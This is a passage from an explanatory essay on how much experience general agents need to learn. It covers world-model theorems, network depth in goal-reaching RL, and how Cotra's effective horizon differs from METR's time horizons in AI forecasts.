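The theorem is about information, but it implies a rough lower bound on samples. If a policy reveals a probability of 0.8 to within 0.06, the learner must have had enough data to estimate it that well, which takes about 45 tries. In general, the number of tries per state-action pair is about (n−1)(1−f)/2, so it grows in proportion to goal depth. Ignoring constants, this comes to 1.8 million queries for the grid, compared with 1.6 billion in the formula for a single goal at a tolerance of 5 steps. Both results imply that the agent has to learn the dynamics, but they require very different accuracy.

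Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. In a finite environment with known goals, any extra difficulty could well come from computation. It can't come mainly from data, because a learner with a sufficiently accurate model can plan without collecting more.

The paper also concludes that there is no model-free path to general agents. It is right that the policy must contain information about the environment's dynamics, but this doesn't settle how to train one. Q-learning with relabelled data stores no explicit model, and if it mastered these goals, the same procedure would recover the dynamics from its policy. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses this information to plan, as the paper acknowledges.

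Real agents fail completely at some goals, which makes the error bound meaningless. Richens and colleagues therefore tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, all of which failed completely at some goals at every depth. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the inverse square root of the depth that the agent could handle at an average failure rate of 4%. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover an accurate model, though the test environment was very small.

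Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. For random policies, f has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the best chance of winning the bet, and nothing can be learned from its choices. With f = 0.1 and 100 tries, the bound for the 80% move is about 0.066, hardly worse than for a deterministic agent. Cifuentes also showed that choices between two alternatives are enough, so the agent has to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

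### Why real agents need less experience

Lights Out is a puzzle in which pushing a switch flips the switches next to it, and the player has to reach a target pattern. A 4-by-4 board has 65,536 patterns and 16 possible pushes, so a learner with a table has to try about a million state-action pairs even though nothing is random. A learner that knows each push always flips the same switches needs only 16 tries, one for each push, even if any of the 65,536 patterns can be the target.

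Most real environments have some structure of this kind, which the worst-case MDPs lack. For example, a door usually opens the same way whatever is on the table behind it.

Pretraining supplies another part of what the agent would otherwise have to learn. A language model trained on millions of programs doesn't have to learn by trial and error what a loop does. It starts with most of the wrong hypotheses in its function class already ruled out or very unlikely. But no theorem gives the number of environment samples that a given amount of text replaces, and text isn't a record of transitions from the environment where the agent will work.

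The total is still large. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates that training the language model GPT-3 took the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading, and that training OpenAI Five took 7,000 years of playing the video game Dota 2. But 7,000 years is only about 2 × 10¹¹ seconds, while a system with just 50 on-off variables has about 10¹⁵ states. Dota 2 has many more variables, so OpenAI Five must have learned things that carried over from one state to another. A developer can also pay for pretraining once and use the result for many goals, much as one shared dataset serves every cell in the grid.

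A more doubtful assumption for a general-purpose agent is that it knows what counts as success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. The article covers *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

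This weakness matters for the bounds because the number of samples needed can grow in proportion to the number of goals when rewards are unknown. If an agent needs separate feedback to learn what a good evaluation, a good argument and a good research plan look like, knowing the dynamics won't remove the need for that feedback.

### Deeper networks and longer computation

A formula in S, A and H gives the same number of samples whatever network the agent uses, but in practice the network can determine whether the agent learns the task at all. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained goal-reaching agents with contrastive RL, without demonstrations or a hand-designed reward. Most earlier work used networks of two to five layers. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied the time agents spent near their goals by 2 to 5 in robot-arm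 tasks, by more than 20 in long mazes for a simulated ant and by more than 50 in some humanoid tasks.

Ratios like these partly reflect how badly the small networks did, but deeper networks also learned different behaviour. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself toward the goal, while with 16 it walked. A 256-layer network learned to vault over a wall that blocked its way in a maze. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers in one ant maze and 64 in a humanoid maze.

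More parameters alone don't explain the gains. A network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 2,048 units in all three environments used for the comparison, although it had far fewer parameters. Larger training batches made little difference to shallow networks but helped deep ones. The deep version of contrastive RL beat the other methods on 8 of 10 tasks. In the humanoid mazes, SAC, a standard algorithm, learned from less experience early on, and the deep networks only caught up later.

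Ghugare and colleagues increased an agent's computation without adding parameters by applying the same block of a network several times before each action. More repetitions generally improved performance across 31 tasks, though performance in the discrete tasks often peaked at about five. In tasks with fixed datasets, the gains were largest in puzzles and object manipulation, and small in mazes that required the agent to join short trips.

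They also trained agents on nearby goals and tested them on more distant ones. The repeated block learned faster than ordinary and deep residual networks on all five tasks and ended up better on four, even against networks with up to five times as many parameters. The biggest difference was on 4-by-4 Lights Out, where the other networks solved almost nothing. Sixteen tries are enough to learn that puzzle's dynamics completely, so the hard part is working out which switches to push.

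A theorem in the same paper describes how an agent might fail this way without anyone noticing in training. In some environments, the best policy with limited computation matches the best policy overall on every training goal but falls arbitrarily far short of it on infinitely many goals that take longer to reach.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

Forecasts of AI progress use the word "horizon" for two quantities that differ from the one in the bounds.

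| Quantity | What it measures | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| H, or 1/(1−γ) | How far ahead rewards count | The agent's steps |
| Effective horizon length | How much data shows whether a small change to a model helps | Seconds of the model's experience |
| 50% time horizon | The length of task that an AI completes half the time | Human working time |

The effective horizon length comes from Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI (AI that would greatly speed up economic growth). The estimate has the form

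training computation = F × h × KP^α

where F is the computation per second of the model's experience, h is the effective horizon length in seconds, and KP^α is the number of data points that a model with P parameters needs. A "data point" is one stretch of experience of length h. Epoch AI explains in a summary of the report that with a long horizon, a single data point can last several years.

Cotra's example is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. With 3 billion parameters and a horizon of one hour, it needs about 65 billion data points, and training costs about $200 million at 2020 prices. With a horizon of one second, training would cost about $56,000 by the same formula.

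This makes the sample complexity grow linearly with the horizon, as the number of steps in the grid does when the agent may waste a fixed fraction of its time. But h is still not the same as H. Two tasks that both last 100 steps may have very different effective horizons if one gives useful feedback after every step and the other only at the end.

Cotra called h the biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. The argument for a long horizon was that transformative AI might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years. The horizon could be shorter because human feedback can reward good long-term choices immediately, and a model may learn most of what it needs from predicting text, where feedback comes with every word. Long-horizon skills might also be simple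 enough to learn from relatively few long examples. If a model needs 10,000 one-step examples for every example that lasts 10,000 steps, the average example lasts only about 2 steps.

The effective horizon is very sensitive to such assumptions. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. A share of 80% gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes, and a share of 20% gives 4.4 years.

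### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's median estimates were about 10³¹ operations for short horizons, 3 × 10³⁴ for medium ones and 10³⁸ for long ones. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, calls its headline date in the 2050s implausibly late and attributes the error mostly to the estimate of algorithmic progress. The forecast assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but later data put the figure at about 200%. Combined with growth in computing power, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

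As the review argues, the choice of horizon hardly mattered to the average, because the high and low estimates roughly cancelled out and keeping only the middle one barely changes the result. But anyone who had confidently picked the short or long estimate would have made a very different forecast, since the two differ by a factor of 10 million, which is nearly 13 years of growth at the assumed rate and about 7 at the later one.

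The review also says that METR's measurements rule out a horizon of seconds, since AI models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This confuses the second and third rows of the table. METR measures what a trained model can do, while Cotra's quantity concerns how much data is needed to train it. If a model that learned largely from predicting the next word can do work that takes a person hours, that is some evidence for a short effective horizon. The evidence is weaker because reinforcement learning on longer tasks has probably contributed too. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, does note that Cotra's definition differs from its own.

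In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve for the AI's chance of success against that time. The 50% time horizon is the human task time at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success. It does not measure how many steps the AI takes or how much experience went into training it.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). It was then about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Cotra raised the year-end guess to more than 100. METR's definition of time horizon gives no basis for using these hours as H in a cubic bound, which would imply that going from 5 to 12 hours takes 14 times as much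 experience.

Difficulty does not even rise steadily with the time a task takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

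The long tasks are also the least well measured. By January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% when the human times were handled differently. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

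Cotra now doubts that time horizons will mean much beyond a few weeks of work, because very long projects tend to consist of shorter tasks that different people can do. An agent that is reliable on each task may need little further training for the whole project. But the tasks often affect one another, just as the choice of shelf on an errand affects the trip to the packing table. Cotra suggests that dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.
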